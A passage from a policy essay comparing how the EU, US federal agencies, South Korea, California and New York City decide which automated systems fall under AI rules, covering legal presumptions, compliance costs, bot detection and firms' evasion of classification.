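Keeping the register was the better choice. The Commission's argument assumes that the exempt systems are low-risk, but at that stage all anyone knows is that their providers think so. Other people use the register to find out which of those claims to doubt. Registration also places little burden on providers, so it is worthwhile even if it has only a small chance of catching a real high-risk system.

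The simplification is harder to defend. Statewatch's *Annex II* preserves an earlier version of the form, which included the member states where the system was on the market and a short summary of the grounds for the exemption. The amendment deleted both. The current form, in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, still includes the provider's contact details, the system's name, purpose and market status, and the condition the provider relies on.

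Suppose a provider registers an "assistant for welfare offices" and selects "preparatory task". A reader cannot tell whether the assistant shows caseworkers the relevant law, which is preparatory, or suggests which claims to refuse, which is not. The provider could make this clear by copying two sentences from the assessment it has already written. Without the list of countries, a Dutch regulator also cannot use the register to find the exempt systems on sale in the Netherlands.

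The Commission encourages buyers to look up the exemption in the database as part of their checks. The city's clerk could look it up before signing a contract, but would then have to ask the provider for the reasons.

### When the authority disagrees

No official approves an exemption. It takes effect when the provider has done its paperwork, and the regulator has to act to undo it. The European Commission's *Article 80* sets out the procedure:

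1. A national market surveillance authority, the body that checks products on sale, has "sufficient reason" to think that an exempt system is high-risk.
2. It evaluates the system against the four conditions and the Commission's guidelines.
3. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply, and may set a deadline.
4. If the provider misses the deadline, the authority can fine it.

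A provider also faces a fine if the authority establishes that it misclassified the system to circumvent the rules. An honest mistake leads to an order rather than an immediate fine. This is fair to a small firm that misread "preparatory", but it gives providers that are unsure a reason to claim the exemption and wait. Suppose compliance costs 30,000 euros and the authority finds one wrong exemption in ten. A provider that wrongly claims the exemption then expects to pay 3,000 euros instead of 30,000, as long as nobody can show that it meant to circumvent the rules.

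The written assessment makes a provider's motive easier to prove. If the provider wrote that its system makes no recommendations while its sales staff were showing welfare offices a "refuse" button, the authority can compare the two. This works only if the provider had to put its position in writing before release, which is a good reason to require the assessment early, even if nobody reads it at the time.

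For some systems, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, reviews the exemption. Under the European Union's amendment, it alone supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, as well as systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. If a large AI company sold welfare offices an assistant based on its own model, the AI Office would review the exemption, but a national authority would do so if a small firm built the same assistant on a licensed model.

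The AI Office can order a company to explain its system and preserve documents, and can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that withholds information it has formally ordered. A national authority that suspects one of these systems must send the AI Office a reasoned request and may wait up to four months to learn whether the office will act, and the exemption stands during that time.

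An exemption also does not expire. The provider has to keep its register entry up to date, but Article 6 sets no date for a new assessment. A document sorter can gain a ranking feature in an update and still be registered as a sorter. The law could require a new assessment whenever the provider changes what the system does with a person's file.

None of this has been tested yet, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet and the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for the guidelines. There is no data on how many providers will claim the exemption or how many will claim it wrongly.

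### Agencies that judge their own systems

US federal agencies also start from lists. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-24-10. The memorandum listed purposes for which AI was presumed to affect people's rights or safety, including decisions on eligibility for government benefits and the detection of fraud against government services. An agency using AI for one of these purposes had to test it, assess its impact and monitor it.

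An agency's chief AI officer could determine that a listed use did not fit the definition, based on a documented risk assessment of the specific system and its setting. The agency had to confirm each year that the determination was still valid, and to publish a summary with the reasons, as far as the law allowed. Outsiders could therefore learn why an agency had released a system from the presumption, which they can no longer learn from the EU's register.

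Memorandum M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 in April 2025. It merged the two groups into one category, "high-impact" AI. It kept the list of presumed uses and still allows a determination that a listed use is not high-impact. A use is high-impact when the system's output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effects on rights or safety.

The official who decides works for the agency that wants to use the system. That official knows the setting better than an outside regulator would and has no product to sell, but a finding of "not high-impact" spares colleagues a lot of work. The main safeguard is publication, which depends on records that agencies have not always kept well. GAO's criticism of their AI inventories concerned an earlier period, but if the inventories are still unreliable, so is any count of the systems released from the presumption.

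OMB's memoranda do not bind cities, so suppose a federal agency bought the benefits tool. M-24-10 addressed the "rules engine" argument more directly than the EU has. It excluded systems whose behaviour is defined only by human rules, but it did not allow a system to be excluded for having few parameters or using a basic type of model. A regression could therefore still count as AI. The agency would need to know where the tool's weights came from, and if someone had fitted them to past cases, it would have trouble calling the tool ordinary software.

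The agency's best chance of release would come later, when it could argue under M-25-21 that the score is not a principal basis for any decision about a claimant, because an official investigates before stopping a payment. The Commission's draft rejects a similar argument on the ground that being singled out is already an effect. Under the American scheme, the outcome would depend on how the agency's own official interpreted "principal basis" and "significant".

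### Asking the ministry first

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places duties on operators of "high-impact" AI in listed fields. These include decisions by public bodies that affect citizens, such as whether someone qualifies for a public service. An operator must review in advance whether its system is high-impact. If unsure, it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm whether it is, and the ministry can consult outside experts.

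An honest firm gains a good deal from this. It gets an official answer before it has spent money on compliance or sold a system that it might have to withdraw. The ministry learns about hard cases while they are still new, and can use them to improve its guidance.

But asking is voluntary, so a vendor that expects an unwelcome answer can rely on its own review instead. Many firms with easy cases won't ask either, so the ministry can infer very little from silence. The penalties add little pressure, because the maximum fine is 30 million won (less than 20,000 euros) and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A ministry that wanted firms with doubtful cases to ask could protect those that do from fines, and treat a listed system as high-impact until its operator asks.

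For the benefits tool, the Korean procedure has one advantage over the European one. The ministry is asked whether an AI system is high-impact, but it could hardly answer that for a "rules engine" without first considering whether the product is AI. A vendor in doubt could therefore get an outside opinion on both questions before the city started using the tool.

| | European Union | US federal agencies | South Korea |
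|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | The provider | An official of the agency that uses the system | The operator, or the ministry if the operator asks |
| Who can correct a mistake | A national authority or the AI Office | Mainly the agency itself | The ministry |
| What a vendor or agency gains from a wrong answer | Delay, and no fine unless it misses a deadline or acted to circumvent the rules | No testing or monitoring duties | Lighter duties, with a small fine at worst |
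| The benefits tool, if it is AI | High-risk, with no way out because it profiles people | Presumed high-impact, but the agency could argue that the score is not a principal basis for decisions | Probably high-impact, since it affects access to a public service |

A law on systems whose status as AI is unclear could borrow from each of these approaches. Vendors would file a short explanation before release, as in the EU, with the reasons published, as under M-24-10. Those unsure whether a system counts could ask for a ruling, as in South Korea. Inspectors would review a random sample of the rest, so no vendor could be sure of avoiding a check.

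### The rational connection

Courts limit what a legislature may presume. The classic American case is *Mobile, Jackson & Kansas City Railroad v. Turnipseed*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1910. A railway foreman had died in a derailment. Under a Mississippi statute, proof that a moving train had injured someone established that the railway's staff had been careless, unless the railway produced evidence to the contrary. The railway argued that the statute was unconstitutional.

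The Court upheld the statute. It required only "some rational connection" between the fact proved and the fact presumed, and a fair opportunity for the other side to present its evidence. Carefully run trains seldom derail, and the railway was free to explain what had happened.

A presumption that public-sector scoring tools have fitted weights would probably pass, since fitting is a common way to build them, but a presumption that every spreadsheet in a town hall contains a fitted model would not. The threshold formula can justify presuming AI even when only 12 tools in 100 are AI, because missing one would do so much harm. That harm is a reason to act, but it does not make the presumed fact more likely, and a court that looked only at the link between the two facts might find 12% too weak.

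The standard is stricter in criminal cases. In *Leary v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court struck down a presumption that anyone who possessed marijuana knew it had been illegally imported. The Court held that the presumed fact must at least be more likely than not to follow from the proven one, so a presumption that is correct only 12% of the time would plainly fail.

A legislature can avoid much of this difficulty by imposing the logging duty on all scoring tools and exempting those whose vendors show that people chose the weights. This puts vendors in nearly the same position as a presumption that scoring tools are AI, without relying on a presumption that is usually false.

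### Reasonable limits

The European Court of Human Rights set its own test in *Salabiaku v. France* (1988). Amosi Salabiaku went to a Paris airport to collect a parcel of food from Africa and left with a padlocked trunk with no name on it. Customs officers found ten kilograms of cannabis under a false bottom. A parcel of food addressed to him later turned up in Brussels. An appeal court gave him the benefit of the doubt and acquitted him of importing drugs. But it upheld his conviction for a customs offence, because French law presumed that a person in possession of smuggled goods was responsible for them.

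The human rights court found no violation. It said that every legal system uses presumptions, even in criminal law, but that states must keep them within reasonable limits that take account of "the importance of what is at stake" and preserve the rights of the defence. The French courts had stayed within those limits because they examined the evidence and would have acquitted the defendant if he had shown that he could not have known what was in the trunk.

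This matters for AI rules because the court can treat a fine as criminal even when the law calls it administrative. It did so in *Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011) with a competition fine of 6 million euros. Fines for breaching the AI Act's high-risk duties can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, so a company facing one could expect the same protection.

That does not rule out presumptions in fining cases. In *Janosevic v. Sweden* (2002), the court accepted tax surcharges that followed almost automatically from incorrect information in a tax return, partly because the taxpayer could ask to be excused. But those surcharges depended on the authorities having shown that the return was wrong. Fining a vendor millions because it lost the minutes of an old meeting would be much harder to justify, since failing to prove that the tool is ordinary software does not prove that the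 vendor broke the law.

The presumption of innocence is barely relevant to registration, because an entry in a register is not an accusation, costs little and is easy to delete. The state can also enforce registration with a modest fine without presuming that the tool is AI. If the duty to register covers any software that a public authority uses to score people, the regulator has to prove only that the authority uses such software and that it is not in the register.

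### Doubt about the words

Neither test covers a case like OxRec, in which everyone knew the formula but disagreed about the law. When the meaning of a penal provision is truly doubtful, courts read it in favour of the accused. American lawyers call this the rule of lenity. European human rights law reaches a similar result by requiring offences to be clearly defined and forbidding courts to extend them against the accused. A regulator would therefore have a weak case if it fined the probation service for its reading of "infers" before any court had ruled on the word.

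Courts can also apply lenity to burdens milder than punishment, such as taxes. In *United States v. Thompson/Center Arms* (1992), a company sold a pistol together with a kit for turning it into a rifle. A buyer could assemble the parts lawfully, or could combine the short barrel with the shoulder stock to make a short-barrelled rifle, which is subject to a special tax and registration. The company paid the 200-dollar tax and sued for a refund. The Supreme Court found the statute ambiguous and decided for the company. Although the case was only about a tax, the leading opinion applied lenity because the same definition also determined who had committed a crime.

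If an AI law uses one definition for both its register and its heaviest fines, a court that hesitates to punish a vendor under an unclear word may read the word narrowly, which would also remove the vendor from the register. Lawmakers who want a broad default for registration should write a separate, plainly worded trigger for that duty and use the disputed term only in the provisions that need it.

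Regulators can also resolve the doubt before anyone faces a fine. Under Article 80, a vendor that makes an honest mistake about the high-risk exemption receives an order before any fine. The same sequence would suit disputes over whether a formula is AI. Once the vendor has a reasoned decision, it can comply with it or ask a court to overturn it, but it can no longer claim that it was never told what "AI" meant.

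## What over-inclusion costs

Even if vendors can rebut a presumption before anyone fines them, the presumption will catch some harmless systems. Suppose a vendor sells cities a scoring checklist whose weights caseworkers chose by hand, and the law presumes that it is AI. This has four costs:

- **needless compliance**, because the vendor keeps logs and writes risk assessments that do no good
- **proof**, because the vendor has to pay someone to show that the rule doesn't apply
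- **regulators' time**, because officials read the vendor's file when they could be inspecting a fitted formula
- **ignored warnings**, because claimants who see an "AI system" notice on every letter stop reading such notices.

The vendor can often avoid most of the compliance work by paying to prove that its system is not AI. Taxpayers and claimants bear the other two burdens and cannot avoid them this way.

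### The price of complying in the EU

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about 6,000 to 7,000 euros for an average high-risk system worth around 170,000 euros. Verifying compliance could cost the supplier another 3,000 to 7,500 euros. Together, these costs come to 5% to 9% of the system's value. An organisation that used the system might also spend 5,000 to 8,000 euros a year on human oversight.

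The far higher estimate of 216,000 to 319,000 euros, quoted by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, comes from a study supporting the Commission's impact assessment. Much of the gap comes from the quality management system that the Act requires of providers, which covers company-wide procedures for design, testing and record-keeping. A medical device maker can extend the system it already has, while a start-up has to build one. Wrongly presuming that a system is AI therefore does the most harm to small firms that are new to regulation.

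The total also depends on how many systems are in doubt. In a 2023 sample of 106 systems used in businesses, appliedAI found 40% of cases unclear. The study's contents page lists critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement as the areas with unclear cases.

About 19 systems were high-risk, 45 were low-risk and 42 were unclear. If the unclear systems divided in the same proportions as the clear ones, about 30 of them were low-risk. Treating every unclear system as high-risk by default would then have cost the suppliers of those 30 a total of 270,000 to 435,000 euros on the Commission's figures, or 6.5 to 9.6 million euros on the higher estimate. The higher total would be lower if some suppliers had several of these systems, because each supplier would need only one quality management system.

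The 106 systems became the first batch in the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024), which grew to 641 systems. The institute's 2026 count of German start-ups left only 11% unclassified. This does not show that the law has become much clearer, because the institute classified each start-up by its riskiest use. One plainly high-risk product was enough to classify a start-up, even if all its other products were unclear. The institute also left out the four exemptions in Article 6, because the Commission had not yet explained them, so some start-ups it rated as high-risk may be exempt.

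### Finding out that a rule does not apply

Even a firm that a rule doesn't cover has to work out that it isn't covered. Besides the 11 employees they watched, Schnitzer and colleagues had 67 others classify their own systems alone with a web-based questionnaire. Twenty-one had difficulty with particular questions, and nine mentioned the one on whether another EU product law required an outside body to assess their product. The AI Act refers to 20 such laws, and answering correctly requires knowing the scope and procedures of each.

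The questionnaire offered definitions, examples and the contact details of an expert. Only 9% of the 67 participants looked up the expert, although the group rated access to one as very helpful. Ten of the observed employees answered a follow-up survey, and half of those said they felt confident using the questionnaire without help. They all worked for a company with more than 100,000 staff, but they took part without their colleagues' advice, much as someone at a small firm would have to.

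Legal training doesn't always help, because the facts may be missing. The appliedAI Institute's reviewers could not classify a program that predicts battery faults, since its status depended on whether a customer used it for safety in critical infrastructure. Software that plans work shifts may be low-risk if it relies on expected customer numbers and high-risk if it relies on employees' characteristics. The provider can easily check and prove which data its own software uses. But if the answer depends on what customers do with the product, the provider has to ask them, and proof takes more work with every sale.

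### A minute for each business

California has published estimates of what rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits would cost the privacy agency that drafted them. According to *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024), more than 52,000 businesses would have to send documents to the agency. The agency would spend $44,625 on web portals to receive them, $63,000 a year on half of one analyst's time, and $66,035 a year on answering consumers' complaints.

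Half a working year is about 1,000 hours, which gives the analyst little more than a minute per business. The cost is low because nobody planned to read much. If an official spent one day on each business, the agency would need about 260 officials.

A regulator with a fixed budget has to choose between covering many firms and examining any of them properly. German authorities may face this choice. The appliedAI Institute found a larger share of high-risk systems than the Commission had forecast, and it warns that the authorities will probably have more systems to supervise than they planned for.

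### Warnings that people click through

Web browsers provide some of the best measurements of how people treat warnings. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million security warnings in two browsers. Firefox users ignored about a tenth of the warnings about malicious software and fraudulent websites. Chrome users ignored 70% of the warnings about a site's security certificate, which often appear for harmless reasons such as an expired certificate. Firefox users ignored only a third of their certificate warnings, so the design of a warning matters as well as how often it is a false alarm.

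Like a Proposition 65 sign, an AI notice on every scoring tool would also tell claimants nothing about the particular tool they are dealing with. Such notices will be common even if nobody applies the rules too broadly. The appliedAI Institute found that transparency duties, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine, were the main obligation under the Act for 26% of the start-ups it classified and for 59% of those building generative AI.

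Regulators have begun to consider notice fatigue. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* lists "lessening notice fatigue" among the benefits of letting makers of connected devices meet two privacy requirements with one notice.

### How California narrowed its rules

California's privacy agency, which voters created in 2020, had to write rules letting people opt out of automated decision-making technology and find out how businesses use it. Its November 2024 draft covered technology that made decisions, replaced human decision-making or "substantially facilitated" it. According to Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, even a spreadsheet could count. A lender whose staff used a spreadsheet to rank loan applicants might have had to let every applicant opt out.

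Nobody knew how many businesses this would affect. Behnke and colleagues began with the 52,326 they thought were subject to California's privacy law, and calculated the cost if a quarter, half or all of them used the technology in ways the draft covered. They assumed that each business would need a software developer for four to six hours a day over 60 working days. At $91.14 an hour, that came to between $21,874 and $32,810 per business. Averaging the three scenarios gave a total first-year cost of $835 million.

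They acknowledged that the starting number was probably too high, because they had assumed that every small business in certain industries handled the data of at least 100,000 people or households. Excluding firms with fewer than five employees would have reduced one group of about 27,000 businesses to 5,541.

The estimate predicted that savings would eventually exceed costs by a large margin. Business groups thought it was too favourable to the rules. In *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, a memo for the California Chamber of Commerce, Genest and Williams (2024) predicted a substantial net loss for businesses, consumers and governments.

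In April 2025 the agency's board told its staff to narrow the rules, and Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that he was pleased. The board's chair, Jennifer Urban, described the next draft as "cut to the bone", as quoted in Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025). The board adopted the final version in July 2025.

| | Draft of November 2024 | Final rules of July 2025 |
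|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | Makes, replaces or substantially facilitates human decisions | Replaces or substantially replaces human decisions |
| Uses covered | Significant decisions, extensive profiling, training of certain systems | Significant decisions only |
| Businesses covered (official estimate) | 13,082 to 52,326 | 5,233 |
| First-year cost of these rules | $835 million | About $140 million (83% less) |

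The agency estimated that the final rules on automated decisions would cost $447.7 million over ten years. It also estimated that the rules cover 10% of businesses, or 5,233, but it based that percentage on its own "knowledge and expertise", so the count is rough.

Almost all of the 83% saving comes from covering fewer businesses. The three original scenarios average about 30,500 businesses. Multiplying the final count of 5,233 businesses by the original cost per business gives $143 million, which is 83% below $835 million. On the official figures, a business that remained covered would save very little in the first year.

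Businesses that the rules don't cover still have to check that they aren't covered. If each of the other 47,093 paid a lawyer for two hours at the official wage of $100.61, the total would be about $9.5 million. This is small compared with the saving. The official method leaves it out because that method multiplies a cost per covered business by the number of covered businesses.

The California Privacy Protection Agency also deleted the term "artificial intelligence" from the rules. Board members wanted to leave the legislature room for a broader AI law, according to IAPP's *CPPA Board tees up new consultation on draft ADMT*. One member of the public objected that companies could now claim that their algorithms were AI and therefore exempt. The agency replied that the rules apply to any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decisions, whether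 or not it is AI.

The agency was right, because a lender gains nothing from calling its formula a "rules engine" when the rule does not mention AI. Casey and Lemley see this as the advantage of regulating conduct. The dispute is then over whether a person really makes the decision.

### What Californians gave up

Under the final rules, technology substantially replaces a human decision when a business uses its output without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, consider it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

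Suppose a lender's software scores applicants and a loan officer uses the score to help decide. Under the draft, applicants would probably have had a right to advance notice, an explanation of how the software was used, and in many cases a way to opt out. Under the final rules, they have none of these if the officer meets the three conditions. Review by a competent person also protects applicants, but an officer can meet all three conditions and still agree with nearly every score.

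The agency dropped other protections as well:

- Insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services are no longer on the list of significant decisions.
- Businesses that use facial recognition and similar technology for important decisions no longer have to test, under these rules, whether it works as intended and whether it discriminates.
- People no longer receive a separate notice after an automated decision has gone against them.
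- Profiling people to target advertising no longer triggers the rules by itself, as Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* also notes.

A business must still assess the risks before it uses the technology for a significant decision, or before it uses automated processing to draw certain conclusions about job applicants, students or employees by systematically observing them.

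It is hard to say whether the narrowing was worthwhile, because the agency gave no dollar figure for what an applicant gains from an explanation or a chance to opt out. It expects the whole package, including the cybersecurity audits, to bring $282 billion in benefits over ten years, but all of that comes from less cybercrime, which it attributes to the audits and risk assessments. Anyone comparing the dollar totals would therefore have seen a saving from the narrowing and no loss.

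The draft would have cost a newly covered business about $27,000 in the first year, and Behnke and colleagues expected later years to cost 15% to 30% as much. For a business that makes 1,000 significant decisions a year, that is $27 per decision in the first year and $4 to $8 afterwards. A notice, an explanation and an opt-out could well be worth $8 when the decision is about a home loan or a job. A business that makes only 20 significant decisions a year, using a spreadsheet, would pay about $1,400 per decision in the first year for the same duties. The agency could have exempted businesses that make few such decisions and kept the wider definition for the rest.

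Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply, so there is no evidence yet on how many people opt out or how often firms use a human reviewer to stay outside the rules.

### When the doubtful party may be a person

Over-inclusion is more serious when a rule meant for machines is applied to people. Suppose the city holds an online consultation on its benefits tool and receives comments from 10,000 accounts, of which 500 are automated. If the city presumes that every account is automated until its owner proves otherwise, 9,500 people have to prove that they are human. If 3% of them cannot or will not, 285 people are excluded from the consultation.

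The city could instead use software to pick out suspicious comments, but such software makes mistakes. OpenAI released a tool for recognising machine-written text in 2023 and withdrew it within months because of its low accuracy. On the company's own test set, it caught 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. At those rates, and assuming that only the automated accounts post machine-written text, the tool would flag 130 of the 500 automated comments and 855 of the 9,500 human ones. People would have written 87% of the flagged comments.

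A much better detector would still have this problem. If it caught 90% of the automated comments and wrongly flagged only 5% of the human ones, it would flag 450 automated and 475 human comments, so slightly more than half of the flagged comments would come from people. The cause is the *base rate*, the share of accounts that are automated. If half of the 10,000 accounts were automated, the same detector would flag 4,500 automated and 250 human comments, and only about 5% of the flagged comments would come from people.

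The errors also affect some groups more than others. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled about 61% of the essays as machine-written. In the city's consultation, such errors would especially affect immigrants, who may have much at stake in how the city checks benefit claims.

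Detection remains difficult even when a detector looks at an account's behaviour as well as its text. *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) tracked the scores that a widely used detector gave 4,134 Twitter accounts over three months. The scores were imprecise, especially for accounts in German, and they changed over time, so the same account could count as a person one week and a bot the next. Both the detectors and the machines they try to detect have changed since these studies.

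A flag is therefore poor grounds for deleting a comment, but it can be a reasonable basic fact for a presumption that is easy to rebut. With the better detector, the city would ask 925 accounts for proof instead of 10,000. If 3% of the 475 people among them failed to provide it, about 14 people would have their comments excluded instead of 285. However, the city would also count 50 automated comments that the detector missed.

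### Proving that one is human

The usual form of rebuttal online is a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. CAPTCHAs no longer separate the two well. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 puzzles and compared the results with published figures for automated solvers. The machines were generally faster and more accurate.

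Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues proposed a replacement in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person, without revealing which person. It would work roughly as follows:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who has not already received a credential from it.
2. The applicant stores the credential on a phone or another device.
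3. When the person joins a website, the device proves cryptographically that it holds a valid credential, without showing which one.
4. The website receives a pseudonym that works only there. It can recognise the same person on a later visit, but it cannot match them with their accounts elsewhere, and the issuer cannot see which websites they use.

The main argument for credentials is that they rely on an identity check and sound cryptography, not on machines writing worse than people. They also limit the number of accounts one person can get. Someone who wanted 500 accounts in the city's consultation would need 500 people's credentials, which would cost 10,000 euros to rent at 20 euros each.

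The rental example also shows that a credential can prove a person is behind an account, but not that the person wrote the comment. Somebody can lend their credential to an AI agent, perhaps for a good reason, such as a disability that makes typing difficult. For a consultation, the city may need only one account per person. But if a law depends on whether the account is automated, the credential does not establish that.

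Critics worry about exclusion. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Some people have no suitable phone, or have good reason to avoid the office that issues credentials. A homeless claimant might be in all of these groups, and is among the people a consultation on benefits most needs to hear from. The city could accept comments on paper or at a counter, but that takes staff time and makes commenters less anonymous.

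One objection is that the privacy protection depends on how well people build and run the system. An issuer that secretly kept extra records, or a website that also asked for a name, could undo it. A government that issued the only accepted credential could also silence critics by refusing to renew theirs. Several independent issuers would reduce this danger, but a person could then collect a credential from each, so five issuers might let one person have five accounts.

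### Duties on the machine's operator

Lawmakers can avoid making people with ordinary accounts prove they are human by requiring operators to disclose which accounts are automated. Operators know this and can disclose it in a line of text.

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote in an election. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. Casey and Lemley criticised the law's broad definition of "bot", but its other conditions limit the harm this causes. A person mistaken for a bot does not break the law unless they also meant to deceive someone about being a machine.

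Those conditions also leave gaps. The city's consultation is neither a sale nor an election, so the law would not apply to the 500 automated comments. The law also places no duty on online platforms, and an operator who hides abroad and uses false names can ignore it.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, whether or not anybody intends to deceive them. The requirement does not apply where this is obvious, given the circumstances, to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". A cartoon robot labelled "virtual assistant" might qualify for this exception, but a natural-sounding voice on the telephone probably would not.

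The exception reduces pointless notices, but providers may not use it much because adding a notice costs almost nothing, while guessing wrong about what is obvious can lead to a fine. The standard of a reasonably observant person could also leave easily confused people unprotected, so under the Act's preamble, providers should consider age and disability when a system is also meant for vulnerable groups.

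It is also unclear what counts as direct interaction, a phrase that the employees in Schnitzer and colleagues' study had trouble with. In the case of the automated comments, for example, a program that posts a comment for officials to read later may or may not be interacting with them directly.

Neither law would stop a determined operator from flooding the consultation. The city could still leave the comments open to everyone, since officials can judge an argument on its merits whoever or whatever wrote it. It would need proof of personhood only if it were counting how many people held each view, for example in a poll on whether to keep the benefits tool. It could then accept a credential, a visit to a counter or a code sent by post.

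## How firms avoid being classified

California's narrower privacy rules spared thousands of businesses, but they also let a lender avoid coverage by having a competent loan officer review each score. A lender may hire an officer who weighs each application, or it may give the title of reviewer to someone who agrees with every score. The second practice comes close to *evasion*, which means changing a system's label, structure or paperwork to escape a rule while leaving its risk in place.

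### When evasion pays

The vendor of the benefits tool can comply with the AI rules for 30,000 euros. Or it can spend 5,000 on a legal opinion and new documents that describe its fitted formula as a "rules engine", and risk a fine of 200,000. If *q* is the chance that the regulator catches and fines it, a vendor that cares only about money evades when

5,000 + *q* × 200,000 < 30,000.

Complying costs the vendor 30,000 euros. Evading costs 15,000 on average if the chance of being caught is 5%, and 35,000 if it is 15%, so the vendor evades at 5% and complies at 15%. The break-even point is 12.5%, or about 11% if a vendor that is caught must also pay to comply afterwards.

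A presumption with a filing duty can raise *q*, the chance of inspection, without extra inspectors. Suppose 1,000 vendors sell scoring tools to cities and the regulator can inspect 50 a year. If it picks at random, each vendor faces a 5% chance of inspection. Now suppose the law presumes that every such tool is AI, and requires each vendor to either register it or file proof that people chose the weights. If 700 vendors do one or the other, the regulator can spend 45 inspections on the remaining 300, giving each a 15% chance of inspection. It should use the other five to check for false filings and fine those much more heavily, or vendors that now evade the rule by not filing will file false information instead.

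But the regulator has to know who the 300 are. Cities keep purchase records, which the regulator could compare with the filings. It has no such list of the tools that private companies use on their own job applicants, so a firm that never files is as hard to find there as before.

### Hiring tools in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 relies on employers to classify their own software. The law covers tools that screen job applicants and candidates for promotion, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

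The technical half of the definition covers tools derived from "statistical modeling" and "data analytics" as well as machine learning, so an employer gains little by calling a regression "statistics" instead of AI. Employers can more easily avoid the other half, which requires the tool to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

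An employer might give a tool's score 34% of the weight in its decisions, and the interview and the CV 33% each. The law covers that tool. If the employer moves one percentage point from the score to the interview, the law no longer covers it, although almost every candidate would get the same result. The employer decides for itself whether the law covers the tool, and doesn't have to tell anybody.

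For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices at 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The missing documents do not prove evasion. An employer may use no such tool, or may have emailed its notice to applicants. It may have posted an audit where the students didn't find it, as two employers later showed. It may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may also have paid for an audit and kept the result private. Some of these are breaches, but an outsider can't tell which explanation applies. The study's title is its term for this uncertainty.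 When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them, which may have been true in every case.

Later counts have the same limitation. After hundreds of hours of searching, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) had found 116 audits by November 2024, covering about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones, which removed the earlier results.

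Apart from the price, employers have a reason to hide an audit because publishing it can help someone sue them. An audit reports impact ratios, which are each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women go through to the next round, the ratio for women is 0.6. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination.

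The city's maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. An employer that thinks publishing a bad ratio adds a 10% chance of losing a $10 million lawsuit would rather pay that fine, even if the city were certain to catch it. Raising the chance of detection would not change that employer's decision. The law would need a higher fine or some protection for employers that publish.

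The published results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and never posted it.

Firms were also unlikely to be caught. The law relies on complaints, and applicants seldom know which software rejected them. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that the audit found only two complaints in two years. When the auditors called the city's hotline about hiring tools, three-quarters of their calls never reached the right department, according to DLA Piper.

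The agency had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, where the state's auditors found at least 17 potential ones. If all 17 were real, the agency caught about 6% of the problems, well below the 12.5% at which the benefits vendor would start to comply. Those companies had at least published audits, and the city had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

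Enforcement may now improve. The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, tells companies to expect a more aggressive agency with more money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission.

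But more inspectors will not stop employers from moving that one percentage point. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. This would remove most of the employer's discretion. It would also cover tools that recruiters barely look at, so the duty should be easy to meet, such as adding an entry to a register.

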